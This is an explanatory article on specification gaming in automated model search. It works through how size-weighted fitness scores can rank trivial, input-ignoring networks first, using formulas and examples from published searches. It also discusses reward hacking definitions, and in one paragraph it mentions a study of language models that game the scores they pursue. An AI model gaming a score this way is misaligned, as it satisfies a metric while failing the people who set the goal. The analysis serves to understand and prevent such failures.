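# Specification gaming in automated model search: size-weighted fitness, trivially small models and validation-error cutoffs

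## Automated model search and what it means to game its score

Automated model search uses a computer program to design machine-learning models. The program proposes a model, trains it, scores it and decides whether to keep it, repeating this many times with little human judgement in between. Most of the work concerns neural networks, which turn inputs into outputs by passing numbers through layers of simple units joined by weighted connections. When the program varies the network's structure, such as the number of layers, their width and how they are joined, researchers call this neural architecture search. The program ranks the candidates by a single number, the fitness, where higher is better.

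The score often measures more than accuracy. Engineers who need a network to run on a cheap chip may use a size-weighted fitness, which combines accuracy with a reward for having fewer parameters. A network can then rank higher by being smaller as well as by being more accurate, and under some scores a network too small to do the task ranks first.

### The search loop

*NAS-Driven Hardware Accelerator Exploration for Edge AI and Quantization Effects* (2026) divides a typical search into three components. The search space is the set of structures the program may propose. The search strategy is the rule for choosing what to try next, and the performance estimation strategy is the method of judging each candidate, most commonly by its accuracy.

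Before the search begins, the designer splits the available data into training, validation and test sets. Training adjusts each network's weights on the training set. The search then scores the trained network on the validation set, which was not used in training, because a network can do well on examples it has memorised and badly on others. The designer keeps the test set out of both training and search and uses it for a final check.

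An evolutionary search starts with a population of random candidates. It trains each one, measures its validation accuracy, calculates its fitness and gives the high scorers more offspring. The offspring are copies with changes, such as an extra layer or a missing connection, or splices of two parents. Then the cycle repeats. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand anecdotes from researchers who run such systems, describes the fitness function as an automated criterion by which the experimenter selects candidates, much as a horse breeder might select for speed.

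Newer searches use a language model to propose candidates. In *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design* (2026), an OpenAI Codex agent inspects the current network and the earlier results, makes one coherent change to the training script and trains for five minutes. It keeps the change if the validation score improves and otherwise reverts it. It repeats this cycle about a hundred times per run. The agent can edit only that script, while the data and the evaluation stay fixed. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026) divides the work among several agents and gives each candidate 30% of its proposed training. It then trains the eight best in full and picks the one with the best validation result. The agents never see the test results.

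Fully training every candidate would take too much compute, so the search trains each one only briefly. *Neural Architecture Search for Traffic Prediction* (2026), a survey, lists other ways to save compute, such as sharing weights between candidates. As a result, the search ranks candidates by an estimate of how good they would be after full training.

### Why designers want small networks

A network's parameter count is the number of values that training can adjust. These are the weights, one for each connection, and usually a threshold, or bias, for each unit outside the input layer. A fully connected layer with $m$ inputs and $n$ outputs has $mn$ weights and $n$ biases. A fully connected network with 32 inputs and 10 outputs therefore has 330 parameters, and adding a layer of 20 units in between raises the total to 870.

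Every parameter takes up storage, and using it takes time and energy. The limits are tightest on microcontrollers, the small chips inside appliances and sensors. According to *Power-Performance Characterization of TinyML Systems* (2026), the program has to fit in the chip's flash storage and its working data in the on-chip memory. For three speech-recognition networks with the same structure, response time was proportional to model size.

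Parameter count only approximates a network's memory and compute needs. *ENAS* (2026), a search system for microcontrollers, found networks that needed about 0.38 times the peak working memory of its baseline's networks at matched accuracy, but they used more flash storage and required more arithmetic. Working memory runs out first on such chips, so a designer might well prefer these networks even if they have more parameters.

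A designer can also keep size out of the score and treat it as a limit. *Measure the Deployment, Not Just the Model* (2026) includes the instructions for a language model that proposes candidates: "Maximize the stated objective, not model smallness." Under these instructions, memory and response time are limits to meet, with no extra credit for staying far below them. The instructions also include a warning that too little capacity can hurt the quality of the result. This wording was evidently meant to guard against a drift towards small networks.

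### Trivial models and their error rate

A trivial model performs no better than one that ignores its input. The standard example predicts the most common class for every input. The widely used Python library scikit-learn provides a trivial model, *sklearn.dummy.DummyClassifier*, which ignores the input features and serves as a baseline for more complex classifiers.

The trivial baseline is the error rate of the best trivial model on a given dataset, and it varies widely between tasks. With ten equally common classes, it is 90%. If 95% of a set of medical scans show healthy patients, a model that labels every scan "healthy" has an error of only 5%, so a model with 95% accuracy may have learned nothing. For numerical predictions, the baseline can be the error of the best constant guess. For one full cycle of a sine wave of amplitude 1, that guess is zero, which gives a root-mean-square error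 of about 0.71.

A model that gives the same answer for every input needs almost no parameters, because it only has to store that answer. If the search space includes models this small, they are hard to beat on size, but their error is at or near the trivial baseline. Whether one of them gets the best combined score depends on how the designer weighted size and error.

### Specification gaming

When a trivial model wins the search, it is a case of specification gaming. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato et al., 2020) defines the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Its main example is a simulated robot arm that was meant to stack a red block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm earned it by flipping the red block over. Krakovna and colleagues attribute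 this behaviour to the misspecified task rather than to a flaw in the learning algorithm.

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people turn it into a target.

Lehman and colleagues report a case from automated program repair that is similar to that of the trivial network. GenProg, an evolutionary system, was repairing a faulty sorting program, and the tests checked whether the program's output was in order. It produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list contains nothing out of order.

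Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), give the idea a formal shape, using a common near-synonym for specification gaming. They compare two ways of scoring the same options, a proxy that the search optimises and the true goal. Their options are policies, meaning rules by which an agent chooses its actions, but the definition carries over to models directly. Write $F(m)$ for the fitness of a model $m$ and $V(m)$ for its real worth to the designer. The pair $F$ and $V$ is hackable if there are two models $m$ and $m'$ with

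$$F(m) > F(m') \quad \text{and} \quad V(m) < V(m').$$

In their illustration, a homeowner wants three rooms cleaned and values them equally, but the robot is rewarded only for cleaning the attic. The proxy reward therefore ranks cleaning only the attic (1 point) above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen (0 points), though the homeowner would value these at 1 and 2.

The definition is strict because one such pair anywhere among the options is enough. A search might never find that pair, and then the flaw in the score does no harm. The definition also lets the designer choose $V$, which matters with size-weighted fitness. Someone short of memory may prefer a tiny network with 90% accuracy to a large one with 92%, and a score that ranks them the same way has not been gamed. The trivial model is a clear case of gaming because hardly anyone wants a network that ignores its input, however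 small the network is.

### NeuroGENESYS, 1989

Model size became part of the score early in the history of the field. Harp, Samad and Guha (1989), of the engineering company Honeywell, presented the NeuroGENESYS system in *Designing Application-Specific Neural Networks Using the Genetic Algorithm*. Their patent, *Genetic algorithm synthesis of neural networks*, filed in March 1989, contains details that the paper lacks.

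NeuroGENESYS stored each network design as a string of bits, called a blueprint, that recorded the layers, the connections between them and the learning rates. The program built a network from each blueprint with random starting weights and trained it by backpropagation, which adjusts the weights by passing the output error back through the layers. It then tested and scored the network. Blueprints with higher scores had a better chance of becoming parents, and the program made new blueprints by splicing two parents together and occasionally flipping bits. The best blueprint of each generation always survived into the next.

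The score was a weighted sum,

$$F(i) = \sum_j a_j P_j(i),$$

where $P_j(i)$ is the result of network $i$ on criterion $j$ and the user chose the weights $a_j$ at the start. The criteria included learning speed, results on a test set, the numbers of units and weights, the average number of connections per unit (the fan-out), and how well the network held up when some of its units were disabled. Harp and colleagues had practical reasons for the cost terms: a fast response calls for a small network, and a network built in silicon needs few connections. Guha and colleagues add that a user who wants computationally efficient networks might give the size terms negative weights.

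Harp and colleagues' first experiment was to recognise digits in images of 4 by 8 pixels. The best networks learned the task perfectly with no hidden layer between input and output. Such a network can only add up weighted pixels for each answer, so it can separate the classes only if flat boundaries are enough (the problem is then "linearly separable"). The result surprised them because it had not been obvious that the digits were so easy to separate.

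According to the patent, the score in that run was learning speed alone, so the size terms could not have caused this. Hidden layers were present in the early generations and became rare because they slowed learning. The number of weights was free to vary and ended at 1,481, about three times the number needed to connect each input to each output once, because the encoding allowed several sets of connections between the same two layers. Networks without the duplicate connections also learned perfectly, but took more than twice as long.

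A second digit run also rewarded low fan-out, weighting it equally with the percentage of correct answers. The winning network had 157 weights and 48 units, a fan-out of about 3.3 weights per unit. Layer sizes had to be powers of two, so the 48 units were presumably 32 inputs and 16 outputs with no hidden layer. The network learned slowly but identified all ten digits when tested. These were apparently the same ten it had trained on, so the result doesn't show whether it could recognize unfamiliar handwriting.

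Harp and colleagues also had the system design networks to reproduce one cycle of a sine function, using different error cutoffs. A loose cutoff typically led to a single hidden layer of two units, the smallest arrangement that can crudely approximate the function, while a tight cutoff led to intricate multilayer networks that fitted the training data very accurately.

NeuroGENESYS used its error threshold to decide when to stop training, not to reject networks that were too small. Training stopped once the error over the previous pass through the data fell below the threshold, or after a fixed number of passes, typically between 100 and 5,000. A network that missed the threshold could still be selected, and the 157-weight digit recogniser won its run without ever reaching its own. A cutoff used for selection would reject any candidate whose error was too high, whatever its size, and NeuroGENESYS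 had no such rule. The closest it had was a structural check that discarded fatally defective designs, mostly those with no path from input to output. This check removed the emptiest networks, but a useless network with a single working path would have passed.

Harp and colleagues give no weights for the sine runs, so we can only infer why the loose cutoff led to such small networks. A two-unit network probably reached the threshold soon enough that extra units could add little or nothing to its score.

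### Small and right, or only small

The 157-weight digit recogniser is tiny and does its task. A network that always answers "3" could be even smaller, but would get only one digit in ten right. A designer can tell which of the two the search has found by comparing its error with the trivial baseline, but not from its parameter count or from how surprising the result is. The recogniser has an error of zero, while ignoring the input gives an error of 90%.

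The comparison is only as good as the data behind it. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which simulated animals had to learn which foods were poisonous. The evolved networks scored highly although they had almost no connections and ignored most of what the animals sensed. Food and poison had always come in strict alternation, so a network could get everything right by reversing its last result without regard to the item in front of it. Measured against a constant answer, such a network looks excellent. The experimenters found the cause by looking inside the networks, and they fixed it by shuffling the order. (Lehman and colleagues leave open whether that run charged for connections.)

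In the published version of *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*, Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune (2015) used a random order throughout. They compared a search that selected for performance alone with one that also minimised the number of connections. The networks from the second search performed better, learning faster and forgetting less. Selecting for smaller networks can therefore improve them when the task offers no shortcut.

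A search can game its score without intending anything. Lehman and colleagues note that evolution lacks foresight and intention, and researchers are speaking figuratively when they say it cheats. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) studies language models, which can write about the score they are pursuing, but its definition requires only that an action scores highly and that the developers or users did not intend it. Harp and colleagues ran a control in which the program drew networks at random, without breeding them, and kept the best scorer. That program would also have kept a useless network if the score had ranked it first.

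## How a weighted score can rank a useless network first

The simplest size-weighted fitness is a sum. Write $A$ for a network's validation accuracy, as a fraction between 0 and 1, and $C$ for a size score that rises as the network shrinks. With positive weights $a$ and $b$, the fitness is

$$F = aA + bC.$$

Suppose the candidates include a useful network $u$ and a trivial model $t$. The trivial model ranks higher when $F(t) > F(u)$. Putting the size terms on one side and the accuracy terms on the other gives

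$$b\,(C_t - C_u) > a\,(A_u - A_t).$$

The left side is what the trivial model gains by being smaller, and the right side is what it loses by being wrong more often. The ratio $b/a$ is the amount of accuracy that one unit of size score makes up for. If $b/a$ is 0.1, that amount is ten percentage points.

The designer can check this before the search starts. If $C$ runs from 0 to 1, the size difference can't exceed 1, so the trivial model can't beat a network that is more accurate by more than $b/a$. The designer only needs to know the trivial model's accuracy and roughly how accurate a good network will be.

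Failing the check doesn't mean that a trivial model will win. The model has to outscore every other candidate in the search, so a single network that is both small and accurate is enough to beat it.

### A worked case: detecting gravitational waves

Deighan, Field and colleagues (2020), in *Genetic-algorithm-optimized neural networks for gravitational wave classification*, used a sum of this kind. Their networks read one second of simulated detector output and decide whether it contains the signal of two merging black holes or only noise. The search starts from an existing network, the seed, and ranks candidates by

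$$S = 0.975J + 0.025C,$$

where $J$ is validation accuracy and $C$ is the fraction of the seed's parameters that the candidate has shed. $C$ is 1 for a network with no trainable parameters, 0 for one as large as the seed, and negative for anything larger.

Half of the examples contain a signal, so a trivial model gets 50% right. The table compares an empty model, which has no parameters, with two hypothetical networks that are 95% accurate. The last column shows each model's score if the designer weights accuracy and size equally.

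| Network | Accuracy | $C$ | Score at 0.975 and 0.025 | Score at 0.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 50% | 1 | 0.5125 | 0.750 |
| Half the seed's size | 95% | 0.5 | 0.939 | 0.725 |
| Same size as the seed | 95% | 0 | 0.926 | 0.475 |

The empty model ranks first with equal weights, but last by a wide margin with the weights that Deighan and colleagues chose. Under their weights, shrinking from the seed's size to nothing raises the score as much as gaining about 2.6 percentage points of accuracy (0.025/0.975), and the useful networks are 45 points more accurate than the empty model.

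If the two weights add up to 1, the empty model outranks the full-size network once the size weight $b$ exceeds about 0.31, the point where $0.45(1-b) = b$. It outranks the half-size network only above about 0.47, because its size advantage over that network is smaller.

The trivial baseline matters as much as the weights, so weights that are very safe on balanced classes can fail on lopsided ones. If 95% of the examples belong to one class, like the medical scans mentioned earlier, and the weights stay at 0.975 and 0.025, an empty model that always gives the common answer scores 0.951. A full-size network with 97% accuracy scores only 0.946. A half-size network with the same accuracy would win with 0.958, so the outcome depends on whether the search finds one.

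What the search actually found was good. Deighan and colleagues ran it five times, with 50 candidates per generation for 50 generations. The best result raised accuracy from 0.71 to 0.79 with 78% fewer parameters than the seed. They describe this as an 11% increase in accuracy, which is relative to the seed's accuracy; in percentage points it is 8. (Accuracy stayed below 80% because they had included extremely weak signals.)

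Their table of the optimised network gives slightly different figures, with an accuracy of 0.784 and a size score of 0.735. By these figures, the weighted score rose by 0.099 over the seed's. Accuracy contributed 0.081 of that and size only 0.018, so the search mostly rewarded accuracy, although the networks also shrank.

With equal weights, the seed would score 0.350, the empty model 0.750 and the optimised network 0.759. So even a badly weighted score can rank a useful network first if a sufficiently compact one exists and the search finds it. However, the search found this network under much safer weights, and with equal weights it might have settled on a different model.

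In another experiment, Deighan and colleagues started from a seed that could not learn because they had deliberately set its learning rate too high. They also changed the weights to 0.95 for accuracy and 0.05 for size. A seed at chance level scores 0.475, while an empty model would score 0.525. When every candidate performs at chance, any reward for size favours the smaller one. The search got past this stage, and by the 17th generation it had found a network with perfect accuracy and about 85% fewer parameters, which works out at a score of 0.99.

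These searches could not have selected the empty model under any weights, because the program could not change the number of layers and typically kept each setting, such as the number of filters in a layer, within 65% of the seed's value. The good results are therefore consistent with the arithmetic but don't test it.

### Automatic Model Selection

Laredo, Qin and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Model Selection for Neural Networks*, gave size far more weight and varied that weight between runs. Their system, also called Automatic Model Selection, is an evolutionary search with very small populations, meant for people without much experience of machine learning. It ranks networks by a cost, so lower is better:

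$$c = 10(1-\alpha)\,p + \alpha \log_{10} w.$$

Here $p$ is the validation error as a fraction, $w$ is the number of parameters, and the user sets $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. A higher $\alpha$ puts more weight on size. (Laredo and colleagues describe a step that rescales the errors within each population, but the costs they print for their image experiments match the plain error.)

Because the score uses the logarithm of the parameter count, cutting the parameters from 100,000 to 10,000 lowers it by as much as cutting them from 10,000 to 1,000. Each tenfold cut lowers the score by $\alpha$, and each percentage point of error raises it by $0.1(1-\alpha)$. A tenfold cut therefore offsets about 4 percentage points of error at $\alpha = 0.3$, 10 at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 23 at $\alpha = 0.7$.

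The main test used MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits. Laredo and colleagues restricted the search to fully connected networks and trained each candidate for only five passes through the data. For each value of $\alpha$, they ran five experiments, each with ten candidates per generation for up to ten generations, and kept the network with the lowest cost. They then trained the three winners for up to 50 passes and evaluated them on the test set.

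| $\alpha$ | Parameters | Accuracy during the search | Test accuracy after longer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 63,370 | 97.2% | 97.4% |
| 0.5 | 40,522 | 94.7% | 97.0% |
| 0.7 | 13,218 | 92.1% | 95.4% |

Laredo and colleagues wanted a small network with more than 95% accuracy, but the formula doesn't include that requirement. During the search, the winners at 0.5 and 0.7 both fell short of it. Longer training later raised all three winners above 95%.

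The losing networks show the gap between the aim and the score more clearly. The five experiments at $\alpha = 0.7$ each produced a best network, and the two that exceeded 95% accuracy during the search ranked fourth and fifth on cost. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the only one clearly above 95% ranked fourth. An error cutoff would have ranked these candidates differently, as a later section shows.

Sometimes the search is at fault rather than the formula. One of the experiments at $\alpha = 0.3$ found a network with 26,506 parameters and 95.2% accuracy. At $\alpha = 0.5$ this network would have had a score of about 2.46, lower and therefore better than the winner's 2.57, but the search there missed it and chose a larger, less accurate network. At $\alpha = 0.7$, however, the same network would have scored about 3.25 and lost to the winner, which had 92.1% accuracy and a score of 3.12. In that case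 the formula itself ranks a network that misses the aim above one that meets it.

None of these winners is anywhere near trivial. The smallest fully connected network in the search space has one hidden layer of eight units, which for MNIST's 784 pixels and ten digits comes to 6,370 parameters. Suppose its training fails completely, leaving it at chance level with an error of 90%. (It would probably do much better in practice, so this is a worst case.) With the size rounded to 6,000, its cost is $9(1-\alpha) + 3.78\alpha$. The winner at $\alpha = 0.5$ has a cost of $0.53(1-\alpha) + 4.61\alpha$. The two are equal when

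$$8.47(1-\alpha) = 0.83\,\alpha,$$

which gives $\alpha \approx 0.91$. The chance-level network needs a weight above that to win, and against the 13,218-parameter winner it needs about 0.96. At $\alpha = 0.5$ it costs 6.39 and would lose even to a flawless network of the largest size the search allows, around 67 million parameters, which costs 3.91. At $\alpha = 0.7$ it would beat that giant, 5.35 to 5.48, but the giant isn't the competition that matters.

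The formula can fail for very small networks. Laredo and colleagues describe replacing the last three digits of the parameter count with zeros so that networks of similar size get the same size score. A network with 850 parameters would then count as having none. The logarithm of zero is undefined, and some numerical libraries return minus infinity for it while others stop with an error. Since lower scores are better, minus infinity would rank the network first at any $\alpha$ above zero, whatever its accuracy.

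The printed costs suggest that the program counts size slightly differently. A network with 31,810 parameters and 93.4% accuracy has a printed cost of 2.5826, which is correct if its size counts as 32,000 but not if it counts as 31,000. Rounding to the nearest thousand would explain this. Sizes below 500 parameters, instead of below 1,000, would then count as zero. The description of the cost includes no special case for a size of zero.

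MNIST networks can't get that small, and neither can those in the paper's second experiment, which uses simulated aircraft engine data with 336 inputs. But networks for a dataset with far fewer inputs could. A network with $n$ inputs, eight hidden units and one output has $8n + 17$ parameters. For a table with 20 input columns, that is 177, which counts as zero under either rule.

The engine experiment also shows how far a search can be from the best available trade-off. Its task was to predict how long an engine would keep running. At $\alpha = 0.6$ the selected network had 33,521 parameters and a root-mean-square test error of 15.74. Laredo and colleagues list a smaller and more accurate earlier network for the same data, with 7,161 parameters and an error of 14.39. When a search with a heavy size weight doesn't return a tiny network, the reason may just be that it tried too few models.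 Laredo and colleagues say this search tried at most 50 different models for each value of $\alpha$.

### Dividing or multiplying by size

Some scores divide accuracy by size instead of adding a size term. Thudumu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *The M-factor*, list several of these, the simplest being accuracy divided by the number of parameters, $A/P$. The trivial model wins under this score when

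$$\frac{P_u}{P_t} > \frac{A_u}{A_t}.$$

With ten equally common classes, a useful network can be at most ten times as accurate as one that always gives the same answer, but it can be any number of times larger. A model with only one bias per class has 10 parameters and 10% accuracy, so it scores 0.01. The 40,522-parameter MNIST network scores 0.000023, about 400 times less. As the parameter count approaches zero, the score grows without limit.

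A minimum size changes the result. Under $A/P$, the 6,370-parameter network at chance level would score below the 40,522-parameter one, which is 6.4 times its size but 9.5 times as accurate. It would still score slightly above the 63,370-parameter winner, which is 9.9 times its size and 9.7 times as accurate.

Thudumu and colleagues also describe NetScore, which is the logarithm of a similar ratio that includes arithmetic operations as well as parameters. The user sets an exponent on each quantity, which can make the score favour small networks less. They note that the score has no bounds. It still goes to infinity as the network's size approaches zero, but more slowly than the ratio does.

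*MnasNet* (2018), a search system from Google for image classifiers that run on phones, uses a more careful version of the same idea. Its reward is

$$A \times \left(\frac{L}{T}\right)^{w},$$

where $L$ is the latency, meaning the time the network takes to respond, and $T$ is the target latency. The exponent $w$ is negative, so faster networks get a higher reward. The engineers set it to −0.07 after observing that doubling the latency usually brought a relative gain in accuracy of about 5%. They wanted good networks of different speeds to earn about the same reward, which requires $1.05 \times 2^{w} = 1$, and that gives $w \approx -0.07$.

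The published results fit this rule closely. The target latency was 75 milliseconds, and the engineers picked three networks from one search, with latencies of 78, 84 and 103 milliseconds and accuracies of 75.2%, 75.6% and 76.7%. The formula gives all three a reward of 0.750.

An exponent this close to zero makes it almost impossible for a trivial network to win on a task with many classes. To beat a network with 95% accuracy on ten equal classes, a chance-level network would have to be $9.5^{1/0.07}$, or about 90 trillion, times faster. *MnasNet*'s task was ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, so a trivial model gets about 0.1% right. To beat the 78-millisecond network, that model would need to be around $10^{41}$ times faster.

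With an exponent of −1, the reward is accuracy divided by latency, apart from a constant, so a chance-level network on ten classes only has to be 9.5 times faster to match one with 95% accuracy. *MnasNet* describes a variant with this exponent but applies it only to networks slower than the target latency. For faster networks the exponent is 0, so the reward is accuracy alone. A trivial model could win under this variant only if every useful network were many times slower than the target. A later section covers scores like this one, which stop rewarding smallness.

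As in the gravitational-wave search, the limited search space was a second safeguard. Each network had to stay close to MobileNetV2, an existing design for phones. The search could add or remove at most one layer in each block and make layers 25% wider or narrower, so it could not produce a network too small to classify images.

With an exponent close to zero, the reward barely changes near the target latency, so the winning network's latency depends on the whole trade-off and may miss what the designer needs. *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?* (2020) reports that trying to hit a fixed latency with this type of reward typically took seven searches with different settings. A designer facing this may be tempted to strengthen the size or speed term until the networks are small enough, which moves the score towards the range where trivial models win.

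### Scores that depend on other candidates

A score can also measure a network against another network in the same search. ECToNAS, an evolutionary system that Schiessler, Aydin and Cyron (2024) describe, compares each candidate with its parent. For $\alpha$ below 1 the fitness is

$$s = \alpha\,\Delta v - (1-\alpha)\,\Delta p,$$

where $\Delta v$ is the gain in validation accuracy over the parent and $\Delta p$ is the candidate's parameter count as a fraction of the parent's. In this system a higher $\alpha$ favours accuracy, the opposite of Automatic Model Selection. At $\alpha = 1$ the fitness is simply accuracy, and at $\alpha = 0$ it depends on size alone.

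If a parent has 95% accuracy on ten equal classes and $\alpha$ is 0.5, an unchanged copy scores $0 - 0.5 = -0.5$. A child that has lost nearly all its parameters and fallen to chance accuracy scores about $-0.425$, so it ranks higher. A half-size child that kept its accuracy would score $-0.25$ and rank above both. The trivial child outranks the unchanged copy at any $\alpha$ below about 0.54, which includes the seemingly balanced setting of 0.5.

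The formula therefore predicts trouble at 0.5 and certain trouble at 0, if a search follows it freely. Schiessler and colleagues tested both settings, along with $\alpha = 1$, on six image datasets from six different starting networks. Averaged over everything, the results were:

| Setting | Test accuracy | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Starting networks, ordinary training | 64.0% | 99,000 |
| $\alpha = 1$ (accuracy only) | 69.3% | 109,000 |
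| $\alpha = 0.5$ | 64.6% | 13,000 |
| $\alpha = 0$ (size only) | 64.1% | 9,000 |

The networks became about ten times smaller but didn't collapse. Even at $\alpha = 0$, the search reached 94.8% accuracy on MNIST with around 6,000 parameters, and 50.0% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, where guessing gets 10%. In a control that picked the winners at random, the networks stayed at about 95,000 parameters, so the selection rule caused the shrinking.

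The likely explanation is that the formula only partly determines which candidates win. Candidates compete in two rounds. The first compares only candidates that underwent the same type of change, such as removing units from a layer, and accuracy alone decides the winner at every setting of $\alpha$. The size-weighted score applies only in the second round, among the winners of the first. The program also rejects degenerate offspring before they compete, and each child inherits its parent's weights, so it starts with most of what the parent had learned. Schiessler and colleagues did not switch these features off one at a time, so it isn't clear which mattered most. Run length may also matter, since each search ended after a fixed amount of training.

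In a further experiment, the size term still led the search to add convolutional layers because they reduced the parameter count. Schiessler and colleagues shuffled the columns of census records and arranged them as 10-by-10 "images". Convolutional layers look for patterns among neighbouring pixels, which were unrelated in these images, so there was no other obvious reason to add them. In 75 runs that started from networks without such layers, the accuracy-only search never ended with any. The search at $\alpha = 0.5$ ended with them in 67 runs, and the size-only search in 74. In ECToNAS, a convolutional layer comes with a pooling step that condenses the data, which reduces the number of parameters later in the network.

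The M-factor, which gives Thudumu and colleagues' paper its title, compares every network with the smallest one in the search space. It is the harmonic mean of accuracy and a size score:

$$M = \frac{2AS}{A+S}, \qquad S = \frac{P_{\min}}{P},$$

where $P_{\min}$ is the parameter count of the smallest network. Thudumu and colleagues chose the harmonic mean because it is low whenever either of its parts is low, which should prevent a network from winning on size alone.

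The formula penalizes a low size score as severely as low accuracy, so a useful network that is much larger than the smallest one can score as poorly as a trivial model. Suppose the trivial model is the smallest network in the space, so its $S$ is 1. On ten equal classes, its M-factor is $0.2/1.1 \approx 0.18$. A network with 95% accuracy scores below that once it is about ten times larger, and at a hundred times larger it scores 0.02. On two equal classes, the trivial model scores 0.67, and a 95% accurate network scores lower once it is about twice the size.

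Thudumu and colleagues avoided this by keeping the search space narrow. Every candidate was a version of the same image network, and the search could only choose between three filter sizes in each of nine layers. They also prevented the search from removing blocks of layers, so that $P_{\min}$ would not drop to zero. The largest filter has 49 weights and the smallest has 9, so no candidate could have more than about 5.4 times as many parameters as the smallest candidate. That range is too narrow for a chance-level model to beat a good one. The best network they found classified 76% of CIFAR-10 images correctly with 284,762 parameters and had an M-factor of 0.84. Those figures imply that the smallest candidate had roughly 266,000 parameters, so the winner was only about 7% larger.

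The same formula would behave very differently if the search space included nearly empty networks. $P_{\min}$ would fall, which would lower the size score of every useful network even though those networks had not changed.

### The scores side by side

The table shows how many times smaller than a useful network a chance-level network must be to rank higher under each score, or how many times faster for *MnasNet*'s reward. The first two columns assume that the useful network is 95% accurate. The third assumes that it is 97% accurate and that 95% of the examples belong to one class. The figures come from the formulas, not from measurements.

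| Score | Ten equal classes | Two equal classes | One class with 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of 0.975 and 0.025 (Deighan and colleagues) | never | never | 4.5 |
| Equal weights, or ECToNAS at $\alpha = 0.5$ (Schiessler and colleagues) | 6.7 | 1.8 | 1.02 |
| Automatic Model Selection at $\alpha = 0.5$ (Laredo and colleagues) | 300 million | 32,000 | 1.6 |
| Product with $w = -0.07$ (*MnasNet*) | 90 trillion | 9,600 | 1.3 |
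| Accuracy divided by size | 9.5 | 1.9 | 1.02 |
| M-factor (Thudumu and colleagues) | 9.9 | 1.9 | 1.02 |

For the two sums, the size score is relative to the useful network. For ECToNAS, the useful network is an unchanged copy of the parent. The Automatic Model Selection row omits the rounding of sizes, and the M-factor row assumes the chance-level network is the smallest in the space.

The last column is a concern for anyone who works with rare events. With *MnasNet*'s exponent, which looks safe on ten classes, a trivial model there needs to be only a third faster to rank first. The weights of 0.975 and 0.025 resist trivial models best because the size term's reward for shrinking below the reference size is capped. If the useful network reached 98% accuracy instead of 97%, its lead over the trivial model would be worth more than that cap, and every entry in the first row would be "never".

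## How a search drifts towards tiny models

A score that ranks a useless network first does harm only once the search reaches that network. Evolutionary searches tend to drift towards it early on, when no candidate can do the task and size is the main difference between them. Once small candidates fill the population, larger ones can be slow to reappear. The most detailed evidence comes from genetic programming, which evolves programs or formulas instead of networks.

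### Selection while every candidate is poor

Take the weighted sum from the previous section, $F = aA + bC$, where $A$ is accuracy and $C$ is a size score that rises as the network shrinks. Suppose that each candidate's expected number of offspring is proportional to its fitness, and that the offspring are exact copies. In one generation, the population's average size score then changes by

$$\Delta \bar{C} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(C,F)}{\bar{F}} = \frac{a\,\mathrm{Cov}(C,A) + b\,\mathrm{Var}(C)}{\bar{F}}.$$

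This is a simple case of the Price equation, a standard result in evolutionary biology. The variance, $\mathrm{Var}(C)$, is positive whenever the candidates differ in size. The covariance, $\mathrm{Cov}(C,A)$, is negative when the larger networks are more accurate. The networks therefore shrink on average unless the larger ones are more accurate by a large enough margin. At the start of a search, every network may be close to chance level, so the covariance is roughly zero and only the size term remains.

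Suppose half the networks are small, with a size score of 0.8, and half are large, with a size score of 0.2, and all of them are right 10% of the time. If accuracy and size each have a weight of 0.5, the small networks have a fitness of 0.45 and the large ones 0.15. The small ones therefore get three times as many offspring, and their share rises from 50% to 75%, 90% and then 96% over three generations. With the weights that Deighan and colleagues used for gravitational waves, 0.975 for accuracy and 0.025 for size, the small networks' share reaches only 60% in that time.

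Large networks would need to be 60 percentage points more accurate than small ones to stop this drift under equal weights, but only about 1.5 points more accurate under the safer weights. The safer weights therefore give the search time to find a network that works.

Many searches select by rank instead, so only the order of the candidates matters. If all candidates are equally accurate, a size weight of 0.025 then has the same effect as one of 0.5. In practice, random differences in measured accuracy would also affect the order, so a small weight would have less influence than a large one.

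In *The Influence of Mutation on Population Dynamics in Multiobjective Genetic Programming*, Badran and Rockett (2010) recount a similar explanation that Edwin de Jong and Jordan Pollack gave for genetic programming. A search can reduce size just by picking the smaller programs it already has, but it has to discover better programs to reduce error.

### Brief training favours small networks

Most searches train each candidate only briefly, and small networks often learn faster at first. *DC-NAS* (2020), which presents a search system for image networks, describes how a conventional search that stops training early therefore picks networks with few parameters, even when larger ones would be more accurate after full training.

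A search can drift towards tiny models even when it scores them only on accuracy. If a large network would eventually beat a small one by five points but trails it by two when accuracy is measured, the search favours the small one. Adding a reward for small size strengthens this bias.

*DC-NAS* deals with this by grouping similar networks into clusters and comparing each network only with others in its cluster. With five clusters, the largest network it selected had about six times as many parameters as the smallest. (Larger was not always better, though: one of the selected networks was 1.87 times as large as another and slightly less accurate.)

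### The smallest model is always on the Pareto front

Designers who don't want to choose weights often use Pareto selection. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front consists of the candidates that no other candidate dominates. When the objectives are accuracy and size, the search returns a range of trade-offs. The designer then picks one and can easily ignore a trivial model at the small end of the range.

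During the search, however, that model competes for places in the population. Only a more accurate model of the same size can dominate a model of the smallest possible size. The most accurate model of that size therefore stays on the front once the search has found it, however inaccurate it is. Its copies stay there too, because identical models tie on both objectives and so don't dominate each other.

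The most common algorithm of this kind is NSGA-II. Liu, Virgolin and colleagues surveyed five years of work on genetic programming with several objectives in *Evolvability Degeneration in Multi-Objective Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression* (2022) and found NSGA-II in about 70% of it. NSGA-II fills the next generation with the whole Pareto front, then with the Pareto front of the remaining candidates, and so on. When a front is too big for the remaining places, it selects the candidates farthest from their neighbours, giving top priority to those at the ends of the front, one of which is the smallest model.

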